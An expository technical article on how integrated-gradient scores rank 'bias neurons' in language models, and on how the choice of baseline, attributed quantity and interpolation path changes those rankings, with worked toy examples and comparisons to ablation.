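# Integrated-gradient scoring of bias neurons: how the baseline and the interpolation path change the ranking

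## Bias neurons and integrated gradients: the background

A bias neuron is a single unit inside a language model that a scoring method ranks as contributing to the model's unequal treatment of demographic groups. The score does not prove that the unit plays this role. Researchers look for bias neurons partly because switching off a few of them takes much less computation than retraining a model. One common way to score them builds on integrated gradients, a method introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) to divide a network's output among the pixels or words of its input. *The Devil Is in the Neurons* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to social bias in BERT and RoBERTa, two models that fill in blanks in sentences. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2026) later extended it to three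 instruction-following chat models and four languages.

### What a feed-forward neuron does

These models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a vector for each token position, and updates that vector layer by layer. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. The feed-forward part multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the outputs by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the neurons' activations, one value per neuron at each token position. BERT-base has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, 36,864 in all.

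Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write the output of such a layer as a sum:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i$$

Here $x$ is the running vector, $m_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $v_i$ is that neuron's row of the second matrix. The row $v_i$ is the same for every prompt, and $m_i$ sets how much of it the layer adds to $x$.

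After the last layer, the model compares the running vector with a stored vector $e_w$ for each word $w$ in its vocabulary and converts the results into probabilities. A neuron's direct contribution to this step multiplies the unnormalised probability of $w$ by $\exp(m_i\, e_w \cdot v_i)$, which raises it if the product $m_i\, e_w \cdot v_i$ is positive and lowers it if the product is negative. When two words are compared, the normalising constant cancels, and the neuron shifts the logarithm of P(female)/P(male) by $m_i (e_{female} - e_{male}) \cdot v_i$. A neuron can therefore push both words up strongly without changing the ratio between their probabilities. In a model of Wikipedia text, Geva and colleagues found a row whose top words included "Her", "She", "Their" and "His". That neuron is clearly related to pronouns, but the list does not imply that it favours one gender.

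This arithmetic covers only a neuron's direct effect on the output. Later layers take the altered vector as input, so a neuron near the bottom of the model affects the output mostly through what the layers above do with its contribution. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* that, for this reason, single low-layer neurons tend to have a marginal effect on the final output. A score for neurons at any depth has to include these indirect effects too, as a gradient does.

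A model may spread one concept over many neurons, so single neurons may not be the right unit of analysis. Some evidence in their favour comes from circuit discovery, the search for a small set of components that accounts for a behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. Circuits of individual neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits that used the coordinates of the layer's output vector. Grammar is more regular than social bias, though, so the result may not carry over in full.

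### The demographic gap

Liu and colleagues gave their models sentences such as "The Gender of this lonely person is", with a blank at the end. Nothing in the sentence indicates a gender, but the model still assigns a probability to every word that could fill the blank. The demographic gap is the difference between the probabilities of two demographic words. If "female" gets 0.30 and "male" gets 0.18, the gap is 0.12. Researchers can also subtract the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Liu and colleagues combined 17 sentence templates, 600 adjectives and 19 demographic pairs into 193,800 prompts.

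Models that write text from left to right need differently worded prompts. Lin and colleagues use openings such as "The doctor is likely a" and call a model's inference stereotype-free if the model gives each group about the same probability. Gamboa and colleagues start from the sentence "Women are always too sensitive about things", blank out the first word, and compare the model's probabilities for "Women" and "Men".

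A gap on one prompt is weak evidence of a stereotype. A model may assign "male" a higher probability than "female" in that position whatever the adjective, perhaps because "male" is more frequent there, in which case "lonely" contributes little to the gap. A neuron that scores high on the gap could reflect either the stereotype or this general preference for "male".

### Integrated gradients for inputs

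The gradient of an output with respect to an input feature is the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes slightly. It describes the network only in the immediate neighbourhood of the actual input, and it can be zero there even though the feature matters a great deal. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over a whole stretch of inputs. Let $F$ be the network's output, $x$ the actual input and $x'$ a reference input, the baseline. The score of feature $i$ is

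$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to its actual value, with all features moving together. The integral is the average gradient along that path, and the factor in front is the distance that feature $i$ moves. The baseline is meant to represent the absence of a signal. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black picture for images and a vector of zeros in place of each word for text. They approximated the integral with a sum and found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the true value.

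The scores have a property called completeness, which means that their sum over all features is $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference in output between the two ends of the path. We can therefore read each score as one feature's share of that difference.

For example, integrated gradients gives both features of $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ a score of 3 when the input is (2, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0). The path consists of the points $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which averages 1.5 over the path, and multiplying by the distance 2 gives 3. The gradient with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1$, which averages 1, and multiplying by the distance 3 also gives 3. The two scores add up to 6, as completeness requires.

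If the baseline is (1, 1) instead, the average gradients become 2 and 1.5, the distances 1 and 2, and the scores 2 and 3. Changing the path also changes the scores. Suppose the baseline stays at (0, 0), but the path changes $x_1$ all the way first and only then $x_2$. The output does not change while $x_1$ moves, because $x_2$ is still zero, so $x_1$ gets a score of 0 and $x_2$ gets 6.

| Baseline | Path | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
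|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | straight line | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | straight line | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| (0, 0) | $x_1$ first, then $x_2$ | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Every row uses the same function and input and satisfies completeness, so a researcher cannot use completeness alone to decide which ranking to believe.

Sundararajan and colleagues knew about this freedom. For a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with the input (1, 3) and a baseline of zero, the straight line gives the first feature all the credit, while averaging over both orders of moving the features gives each half. They call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective". They justify the straight line with axioms, mainly the one requiring that two interchangeable features with equal values get equal scores. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations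 of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) provides four sets of axioms that each single out the method within a class of attribution methods. Such axioms support a straight path from a given baseline but do not determine which baseline to use.

### From inputs to neurons

To score neurons, we split the network in two at an inner layer. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) writes the network as $F(x) = G(H(x))$, where $H$ computes that layer's activations and $G$ computes everything after them. The activations are the inputs to $G$, so the formula applies as before, with a neuron's activation in place of the input feature.

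Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, applied integrated gradients to neurons in BERT to find those that express facts, such as the capital of Ireland. They raised a neuron's activation from 0 to its actual value in 20 steps and accumulated the gradient of the correct answer's probability. Liu and colleagues kept the procedure but replaced the correct answer's probability with the demographic gap, and the resulting method is called integrated gap gradients, or IG².

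Hidden units can also be scored without changing the path. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) still interpolates the input, but calculates how much of the attribution flows through each hidden unit. Arora and colleagues list further variants and say there are so many because the 2017 paper defined the method for inputs and never applied it to internal units. They add that the variants need not satisfy the original axioms. A neuron score called "integrated gradients" may therefore lack completeness, and two such scores for the same neuron may measure different things.

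### Ablation as the check on a score

A gradient score is a calculation about what a neuron contributes. An ablation changes the neuron and measures what happens to the output. Three versions recur in this literature:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0 and runs the rest of the model as usual.
- Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over a dataset.
- Activation patching sets it to the value the neuron takes on a counterfactual prompt, for instance the same sentence with "happy" in place of "lonely".

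In each case the effect is the output of the normal run minus the output of the altered run, so it depends on the replacement value. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that zero typically lies outside the range of conditions in which a network learned to operate, so the output may change for that reason alone. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled than zero, but generally recommend patching in activations from another prompt. In their example, replacing activations from "The Colosseum is in" with those from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark and keeps the language and type of question the same. Zeroing removes everything the neuron carries, including grammatical information. This matters for a bias neuron because a model that no longer processes the sentence correctly may also show a smaller gap.

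Researchers use gradients mainly because ablating every neuron takes too much computation. Liu and colleagues have 1,700 prompts for each demographic pair and type of adjective, and ablating the 36,864 neurons of BERT-base one at a time on just one of these sets would take about 63 million runs. A single backward pass gives the gradient for all neurons. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the patching effect as the exact quantity, given a prompt and its counterfactual, and gradient methods as approximations that need less computation. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), a study of models that get stuck repeating themselves, uses a common compromise. It scores every neuron in a layer by gradient times activation, then zeroes the top candidates one by one.

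In an early comparison on an image classifier, Dhamdhere and colleagues correlated scores with the drop in output after ablation, over 100 images. The correlation was 0.79 for their own path-based score, 0.92 for gradient times activation, and 0.07 for activation alone. They did not conclude that gradient times activation was better, arguing that the test favours it because removing units one at a time resembles taking a gradient. The correlation for activation alone is too low to be explained this way.

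The usual check on bias neurons is to zero a whole list of them at once. Liu and colleagues did this in FairBERTa, a version of RoBERTa with additional training against stereotypes. Zeroing the neurons that IG² had picked reduced the female–male gap on prompts with negative adjectives by 22.98%, while zeroing an equal number of random neurons made very little difference. This is decent evidence for the list as a group, but little evidence about the order within it or whether a quite different list would have done as well.

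A small ablation effect is also hard to interpret. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that take over when a researcher disables the usual ones, and they cite a case where the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. An important neuron can therefore look minor under ablation. Ablation is still the best check available because it actually changes the model, but it has its own settings. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) names the replacement value, the output metric and the reference distribution as choices that researchers often leave implicit.

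### Which parts of a ranking survive?

Comparing two lists of neurons takes a measure of overlap. The Jaccard index divides the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one of them:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The Jaccard index runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists, and it is stricter than the percentage of shared items. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) compares integrated gradients with another gradient-based score on a grammatical task in the small model Pythia-1B. The two methods share 44 of their top 50 neurons, which is 88% of each list but a Jaccard index of 44/56, or 0.79.

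Agreement this high is not guaranteed. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) treats a circuit as the product of eight analytic choices, including the ablation method, the metric, the size threshold and the wording of the prompts. Circuits found under different choices had an instability of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. The search therefore finds something real, but the result still depends on the analyst's choices. The study covers only circuits, in one model and on one task, and there are few direct tests of this kind on bias neurons.

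Ranking bias neurons involves similar choices of the output to attribute, the baseline, the path, the number of steps and the cut-off for the list. The integrated-gradients formula does not determine any of these for neurons. If a neuron ranks high only under one combination, its position may reflect the method more than the model, so it matters which parts of the ranking stay the same when the choices change.

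## The quantity being attributed: gap, absolute gap, entropy or divergence

Integrated gradients divides a number among neurons, so a researcher first has to choose the number. This is fairly easy for a fact, because the researcher can use the probability the model gives the correct answer. The choice is less clear for a social bias, and researchers have used the probability of a single word, the difference between two probabilities, the absolute value of that difference, entropy, and divergence. The choice can change which neurons rank highest even if the prompts, baseline and path stay the same.

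### One answer's probability

For facts, Dai and colleagues attributed the probability of the correct answer. Take a neuron at the position of the blank. Let $m$ be its activation, $\bar m$ the value it actually takes on the prompt, and $P(y \mid m)$ the probability of the word $y$ when we set the neuron to $m$. With $y^*$ as the correct answer, the score is

$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar m \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(y^* \mid \alpha \bar m)}{\partial m}\, d\alpha$$

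The baseline is zero. If only this neuron's activation changes along the path, completeness means that the score equals $P(y^* \mid \bar m) - P(y^* \mid 0)$. A score of 0.05 then means that raising the activation from zero to $\bar m$ adds five percentage points to the probability of the correct answer. Completeness also applies to the other targets below, so we can compare them by their values at the two ends of the path.

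Newer work still attributes the probability of the correct answer. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) does so for neurons in left-to-right models, using a modified form of integrated gradients. Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, apply the original score to bias by asking questions that have a correct answer. For example, they attribute the probability of "No" as the answer to "Do you think that race influences problem-solving skills?" They build 225 questions from 25 concepts, three question types and three demographic dimensions.

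Pan and colleagues look for neurons that are supposed to help a model recognise bias, so they amplify these neurons instead of switching them off. Changing the target in the same formula can therefore produce a list of neurons that need the opposite treatment. The target is also not very specific, because two of the three question types have "Yes" as the expected answer. A neuron that favours "Yes" after any question would score well on most of the set.

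### The difference between two groups

Liu and colleagues argue that a single answer is the wrong target for a stereotype, because a stereotype lies in how a model treats one group compared with another. No answer to "The Gender of this lonely person is" is correct, and a high probability for "female" shows no bias if "male" is just as probable. Their score, IG², therefore attributes the gap between two demographic words $d_1$ and $d_2$:

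$$\mathrm{IG}^2 = \bar m \int_0^1 \frac{\partial\, \bigl|P(d_1 \mid \alpha \bar m) - P(d_2 \mid \alpha \bar m)\bigr|}{\partial m}\, d\alpha$$

The vertical bars take the absolute value, so the target is the size of the gap, whichever group is ahead. In practice, the integral becomes an average over 20 points:

$$\mathrm{IG}^2 \approx \frac{\bar m}{20} \sum_{k=1}^{20} \frac{\partial\, \bigl|P(d_1 \mid \tfrac{k}{20} \bar m) - P(d_2 \mid \tfrac{k}{20} \bar m)\bigr|}{\partial m}$$

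The points run from one twentieth of the activation to the full activation, so the sum includes the gradient at the full activation but not at the baseline.

Each of their 17 templates has one slot for a demographic dimension and one for an adjective. The nine dimensions, which include gender, religion and occupation, have 19 word pairs in total, such as poor–rich, Muslim–Catholic and driver–doctor. The 100 negative and 100 positive adjectives each appear in base, comparative and superlative form, which makes six types. Combining the 19 pairs with the six types gives 114 "judged" pairs, for example female–male with negative adjectives.

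Some of the pairs are poorly matched. In Liberal–communism, "Liberal" can describe a person but "communism" names a doctrine, so a model may prefer one of them in "This lazy person's Politics is" partly for grammatical reasons. A gap score attributes this grammatical preference to neurons along with any stereotype.

### Pooling two separate lists

To compare the gap with a simpler approach, Liu and colleagues set up a method called Union_IG. It attributes each group's word separately and pools the neurons:

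$$\mathrm{Union\_IG} = N(d_1) \cup N(d_2)$$

Here $N(d)$ is the set of neurons that ordinary integrated gradients selects when the target is the probability of $d$.

Because differentiation is linear, the score for the signed gap $P(d_1) - P(d_2)$ is the single-word score for $d_1$ minus the single-word score for $d_2$. A neuron that adds equally to both probabilities therefore has a gap score of zero, but it ranks high on both of the lists that Union_IG pools. A neuron that widens the gap by lowering the probability of one group's word may be on neither list, because its single-word scores are negative or close to zero.

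Suppose a model gives "female" a probability of 0.30 and "male" 0.18. The table shows three invented neurons, the probabilities the model would give with each one set to zero, and the resulting scores. Both gaps are female minus male.

| Neuron | P(female), P(male) with the neuron at zero | Score on P(female) | Score on P(male) | Score on the probability gap | Score on the logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
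| A | 0.15, 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | −1.10 |
| B | 0.20, 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0 |
| C | 0.29, 0.20 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

Neuron A ranks first for both words, although the probability gap is 0.12 with or without it. It probably has more to do with words for gender in general than with a preference between them. Liu and colleagues found that zeroing the pooled neurons heavily damaged their models' language ability. They attribute this to Union_IG picking up everything related to either group, including useful knowledge, and neuron A fits that explanation. The pooled list can also be up to twice as long as either original list, which may account for some of the damage.

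### Probabilities or logits

The last two columns of the table differ, and the papers on IG² don't make clear which one they use. Liu and colleagues refer to a "logits gap", but the $P$ in their formula is a probability. Gamboa and colleagues also use "logit gap" for a difference between two probabilities.

Softmax, which converts logits to probabilities, involves a sum over the whole vocabulary, so the probability of "female" depends on the logits of all other words. The difference between two logits depends only on those two logits and, as *Forbidden Facts* (2023) points out, equals the difference between the corresponding log-probabilities. In our example, the logit gap is $\log(0.30/0.18)$, or 0.51.

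The gradients show what this changes. Let $z'_w$ be the rate at which the logit of word $w$ changes as the neuron's activation rises. For a single word $d$,

$$\frac{\partial P(d)}{\partial m} = P(d) \sum_k P(k)\,(z'_d - z'_k)$$

where $k$ runs over the vocabulary. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the corresponding result for heatmaps of image classifiers, where the heatmap for a class's probability is a weighted sum of its logit heatmap's differences from those of all other classes. Even a single-word probability thus involves a comparison, but with every other word and not specifically with the other group.

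Subtracting the expression for $d_2$ from the one for $d_1$ gives the gradient of the probability gap. If a neuron raises both logits at the same rate $r$, the result is

$$\bigl(P(d_1) - P(d_2)\bigr)\,(r - \bar z'), \qquad \bar z' = \sum_k P(k)\, z'_k$$

This is zero only if the two groups are already level or if the neuron raises the average logit just as fast. Neuron B in the table raises the logits of "female" and "male" equally, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at 5 to 3 and B's logit-gap score is zero. But both words gain probability from the rest of the vocabulary, and the probability gap grows from 0.08 to 0.12. B therefore ranks first on the probability gap, while C ranks first on the logit gap. This is awkward for IG², because one reason to attribute a gap was to leave out neurons that promote both groups' words.

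Probabilities also give prompts unequal weight. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001 to two groups' words, the first is three times as likely, but the gap is only 0.002, a sixtieth of the gap in our example. An average over many prompts will therefore mostly reflect those where the model is fairly likely to use a demographic word at all. When a word is already near certain, large changes in the logits barely change its probability. *Forbidden Facts* calculates that raising a word from 99% to 99.9999% takes 9.22 more logits, for a gain of less than one percentage point.

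*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) calls the logit difference the standard measure in activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda support using it because it is mostly linear in the model's running vector and cancels components that boost both answers. A component's effect on a probability, by contrast, depends heavily on the starting probability.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much the choice of metric matters. They used GPT-2 small and sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found the attention heads responsible. Zhang and Nanda patched each head and flagged it if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. When the altered prompt had "Mary" in place of the second "John", they flagged 6 of the 13 heads in the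 main classes using the probability of the right name, and 7 using the logit difference. The difference came from the heads that push against the right answer. With random noise instead of a swapped name, the counts were 6 and 8.

So the metric slightly changed the list of heads. The result may not carry over to neurons, but a neuron that suppresses one group's word plays a similar role to a head that suppresses an answer, and a search for bias that missed it would leave out something important.

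Other arguments favor probabilities. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) uses both measures, because logits reveal components that demote an answer, while probabilities show how the answer compares with the whole vocabulary. Probabilities also make it easier to compare models with different logit scales. For image classifiers, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) suggests that path methods such as integrated gradients may be more robust with probabilities, whereas *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that integration-based methods did better with logits.

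A single logit is a poor target. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged, but *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows that it can badly distort the heatmap for one logit. The logit gap does not have this problem, because the added amount cancels. It seems the better target for finding which group a model is biased toward, while the probability gap makes more sense for measuring how often the model will output one group's word.

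### The absolute value

The absolute value in the IG² formula can move a neuron from the top of a ranking to the bottom. Suppose $P(d_1) - P(d_2)$ is −0.3 with the neuron at zero and +0.2 at its actual activation. The signed score is 0.2 − (−0.3) = +0.5, which is very high. The absolute gap starts at 0.3, falls to zero and then rises to 0.2, so its score is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. Taking the absolute value reverses the sign of the gradient wherever $P(d_2)$ is greater than $P(d_1)$, so the first part of the path contributes −0.3 to the score instead of +0.3.

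The gap score reflects the neuron's strong push towards the first group, while the absolute-gap score reflects that the two groups are closer together with the neuron than without it. Zeroing the neuron would increase the size of the gap from 0.2 to 0.3, so a researcher looking for neurons to switch off should not choose this one. A researcher who used the absolute gap to find out why the model favours the first group would miss a very important neuron.

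Gamboa and colleagues write the formula without the absolute value but still call it IG². They subtract the probability of the less biased answer from that of the more biased one, so in "Women are always too sensitive about things" the target is P(Women) − P(Men). They can do this because each of their sentences comes with a stereotyped answer. The prompts of Liu and colleagues do not specify whether "lonely" should go with "female" or "male", so an absolute gap is more natural there. With the signed gap, however, a model that strongly prefers "Men" in the sentence about women gets a large negative value and counts as unbiased, although it also treats the groups unequally.

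The signed gap (male minus female) and the absolute gap can rank neurons differently even if the gap never changes sign along a path. In a hypothetical set of 100 prompts, "male" is ahead on 60 and "female" on 40. One neuron always shifts the gap by 0.1 towards "male". Its average score is 0.10 on the signed gap but only 0.02 on the absolute gap, because it narrows the gap on 40 prompts. Another neuron always shifts the gap by 0.1 towards whichever group is ahead, so it averages 0.02 on the signed gap and 0.10 on the absolute gap. The first neuron could simply reflect a general preference for the word "male", while the second amplifies whatever preference the prompt produces.

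### More than two groups: entropy and divergence

Lin and colleagues object that fixed pairs miss relations between pairs. IG² can compare "driver" with "doctor" and "waiter" with "lawyer", but not "driver" with "waiter" unless someone adds that pair. The objection is fair because the dataset of Liu and colleagues contains only three of the 15 possible pairs of its six occupations. Running IG² on all 15 would solve this, but the researcher would have to combine 15 scores for each neuron.

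Lin and colleagues instead use one number for the whole distribution over groups. Their first score, Forward-IG, attributes the inverse of the entropy $H$:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad \text{Forward-IG} = \bar m \int_0^1 \frac{\partial\, \bigl[H\bigl(p(\cdot \mid \alpha \bar m)\bigr)\bigr]^{-1}}{\partial m}\, d\alpha$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of group $i$. Entropy is highest when all groups are equally probable and falls to zero as the model becomes certain of one group, so its inverse rises with certainty. Like the absolute gap, entropy doesn't depend on which group is more probable, so a neuron that turns a 90% preference for "male" into a 90% preference for "female" scores zero on both.

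The inverse entropy has no upper limit, which may distort averages. For two groups, it is 1.4 at 50/50, 3.1 at 90/10, 17.9 at 99/1 and 126 at 99.9/0.1. The last step adds about 109 to the inverse entropy but only 0.018 to the probability gap. Since Lin and colleagues average Forward-IG over prompts, a few prompts on which the model is almost certain could determine much of the ranking. Their selection of prompts may make this worse, because they choose the adjectives and nouns with the lowest entropy, such as "nurturing" and "cheerleader" for gender in Llama 3.1.

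Their second score, Backward-IG, starts from the group and looks at which stereotyped words the model associates with it. One prompt specifies that a person is male, another that the person is female, and the model has to choose a noun or adjective from the same list. The target is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the resulting distributions $p_1, \dots, p_n$, one for each group:

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, \bar p), \qquad \text{Backward-IG} = \bar m \int_0^1 \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha \bar m)}{\partial m}\, d\alpha$$

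Here $\bar p$ is the average of the distributions, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution departs from another. The JSD is zero if the model assigns each word the same probability for every group, and it cannot exceed $\log n$.

The two targets can give different results for the same model. If a model prefers "male" equally after every noun, the inverse entropy is high, but the model may still choose the same nouns for men and women, which makes the divergence zero. Backward-IG is therefore less likely to count a general preference for one group's word as a stereotype. However, a neuron usually takes a different value on each group's prompt, and Backward-IG's formula has a single $\bar m$ and does not specify which value to use.

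Lin and colleagues compute both scores for the inputs of the projection layer, which turns the final running vector into logits. They call these inputs neurons, but the inputs are coordinates of the running vector, not feed-forward neurons. They chose this layer because changes there reach the output directly. In Llama 3.1, the average Forward-IG for gender was about 17,000 times as large there as in the first layer. In the smaller Llama 3.2, the ratio ranged from about 4 to 1,300, depending on the score and the demographic attribute. These ratios are a good reason not to intervene in the first layer, but they are little evidence about feed-forward neurons in the upper layers.

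The path also matters less at the projection layer when the target is a logit gap. Each logit is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, so the gradient of the gap is constant, and integrated gradients reduces to the activation times the difference between two weights. With entropy or divergence as the target, the gradient varies along the path. Lin and colleagues report better debiasing results for Forward-IG and Backward-IG, but these methods differ from the published IG² in both the target and the units they score, so the results don't show which change helped.

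## The interpolation path: one neuron, a whole layer or the input

A neuron's score averages gradients as its activation moves from its baseline to its actual value. The interpolation path determines the values of the other neurons during this change. They can keep their actual values (a single-neuron path), move together with the neuron (a layer path), or be computed from a gradually changing input (an input path). Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, count the path among five choices that define an attribution method, and argue that no method is free of such assumptions. The choice of path can reverse a ranking of neurons even if the target and the baseline stay the same.

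### Moving one neuron

Let $g(m)$ be the target, for instance the demographic gap, when we set one neuron to $m$ and leave every other neuron in its layer at its actual value. The layers above respond as usual. With the baseline $m'$ and the actual activation $\bar m$, the score is

$$\mathrm{IG} = (\bar m - m') \int_0^1 g'\bigl(m' + \alpha(\bar m - m')\bigr)\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the activation $m = m' + \alpha(\bar m - m')$ goes from $m'$ to $\bar m$, and $dm = (\bar m - m')\,d\alpha$. Substituting $m$ for $\alpha$ gives an ordinary integral, and the fundamental theorem of calculus gives its value:

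$$\mathrm{IG} = \int_{m'}^{\bar m} g'(m)\, dm = g(\bar m) - g(m')$$

The first term is the output of the normal run, and the second is the output with the neuron fixed at $m'$. The score is therefore exactly the effect of ablating that neuron. It equals the zero-ablation effect if $m' = 0$, the mean-ablation effect if $m'$ is the neuron's average, and the patching effect if $m'$ comes from a counterfactual prompt. Isolated kinks in $g$, such as the point where an absolute gap is zero, do not change this result.

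When only one neuron's activation changes, the shape of the path doesn't affect the score. Even if the activation overshoots its actual value and comes back, the score depends only on where the activation starts and ends. The shape of the path can affect a ranking only if the activations of several neurons change together.

The identity also removes the usual reason for using gradients. Comparing the normal run with one run in which the neuron is fixed at $m'$ gives the exact score, while the 20-step sum only approximates it and takes 20 forward and 20 backward passes per neuron. If the 20-step scores agree with the effects of zeroing neurons one at a time, this only confirms that 20 steps were enough.

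However, the identity applies only to ablation at the position where the neuron is scored, which for Liu and colleagues is the blank. Zeroing the neuron at every position in the sentence may have a different effect.

### Moving a whole layer

Suppose a layer has three neurons with activations $a$, $b$ and $c$, all equal to 1, and the target is

$$G = \min(1, a + b) + 0.2c$$

The baseline is zero for all three neurons. Neurons $a$ and $b$ have the same effect, and either one alone brings the first term to its maximum. With all three active, $G$ is 1.2.

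On single-neuron paths, $a$ gets a score of 0 because $b$ is still at 1, which keeps the first term at 1 whatever the value of $a$. Neuron $b$ gets 0 for the same reason, and $c$ gets 0.2.

On the layer path, all three activations equal $\alpha$. The sum $a + b$ is $2\alpha$, which reaches 1 halfway along the path. The gradient with respect to $a$ is therefore 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, an average of 0.5. Neuron $b$ also gets 0.5, and $c$ gets 0.2 as before.

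If the path instead moves $a$ all the way before moving $b$, the first term rises from 0 to 1 while $a$ moves, and $b$ then adds nothing.

| Path | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Score of $c$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron at a time, others at their actual values | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Whole layer, straight line | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Whole layer, $a$ before $b$ | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

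Neuron $c$ ranks first on single-neuron paths and last on the straight layer path. A researcher who can switch off only one neuron should choose $c$, because removing $a$ or $b$ alone has no effect. For choosing two neurons, the layer path gives the better ranking, because removing $a$ and $b$ together lowers $G$ by 1, while removing $c$ with either of them lowers it by only 0.2.

This matters for bias neurons because researchers usually zero a whole list of them. If two neurons both push a model towards "male" and either alone is enough, both will get low single-neuron scores.

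The layer path isn't always better. With $G = ab + 0.6c$ and the same activations, removing either $a$ or $b$ lowers $G$ by 1, and removing $c$ lowers it by 0.6. On the layer path, the gradient with respect to $a$ is $b$, which averages 0.5, so $a$ and $b$ each score 0.5 and $c$ ranks first with 0.6. The layer path has to split the loss of 1 between $a$ and $b$, even though removing either one causes all of it. Single-neuron scores count that loss twice and add up to 2.6, although $G$ is only 1.6.

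So single-neuron scores add up to less than the combined effect of neurons that can replace each other, and to more than the combined effect of neurons that depend on each other. Layer-path scores always add up to the effect of ablating the whole layer, but an individual score may not match the effect of any ablation.

A layer path can also fail to produce a score. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The function has a kink wherever $x_1 = x_2$, which is true along the whole straight line between these points, so its partial derivatives do not exist anywhere on the path. This is unlikely inside BERT because its activation function is smooth. The absolute value in the IG² formula has a kink, but this is a problem only if the two groups' values stay exactly equal over a stretch of the path.

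### Moving the input

On an input path, the researcher blends two inputs and lets the model calculate all activations from the blend. Let $x(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$ be the blended input, $F$ the output and $y$ the activation of one neuron. By the chain rule, the gradient of $F$ with respect to an input feature is a sum of terms, one for each neuron the signal can pass through. Dhamdhere and colleagues keep the term for $y$ and add it up over all input features. They call the result the neuron's conductance:

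$$\mathrm{Cond}^y = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Calculating this took custom gradient operations and scaled badly. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a shortcut. The sum of $(x_i - x'_i)\,\partial y/\partial x_i$ over all features is just the rate at which $y$ changes as $\alpha$ grows. Conductance therefore simplifies to

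$$\mathrm{Cond}^y = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha \;\approx\; \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\Big|_{x^{(k)}} \bigl(y(x^{(k)}) - y(x^{(k-1)})\bigr)$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th of $n$ evenly spaced blends. Each step multiplies the current gradient by the distance the activation has just moved. This is integrated gradients on the hidden layer, along whatever curve the activations follow while the input moves in a straight line.

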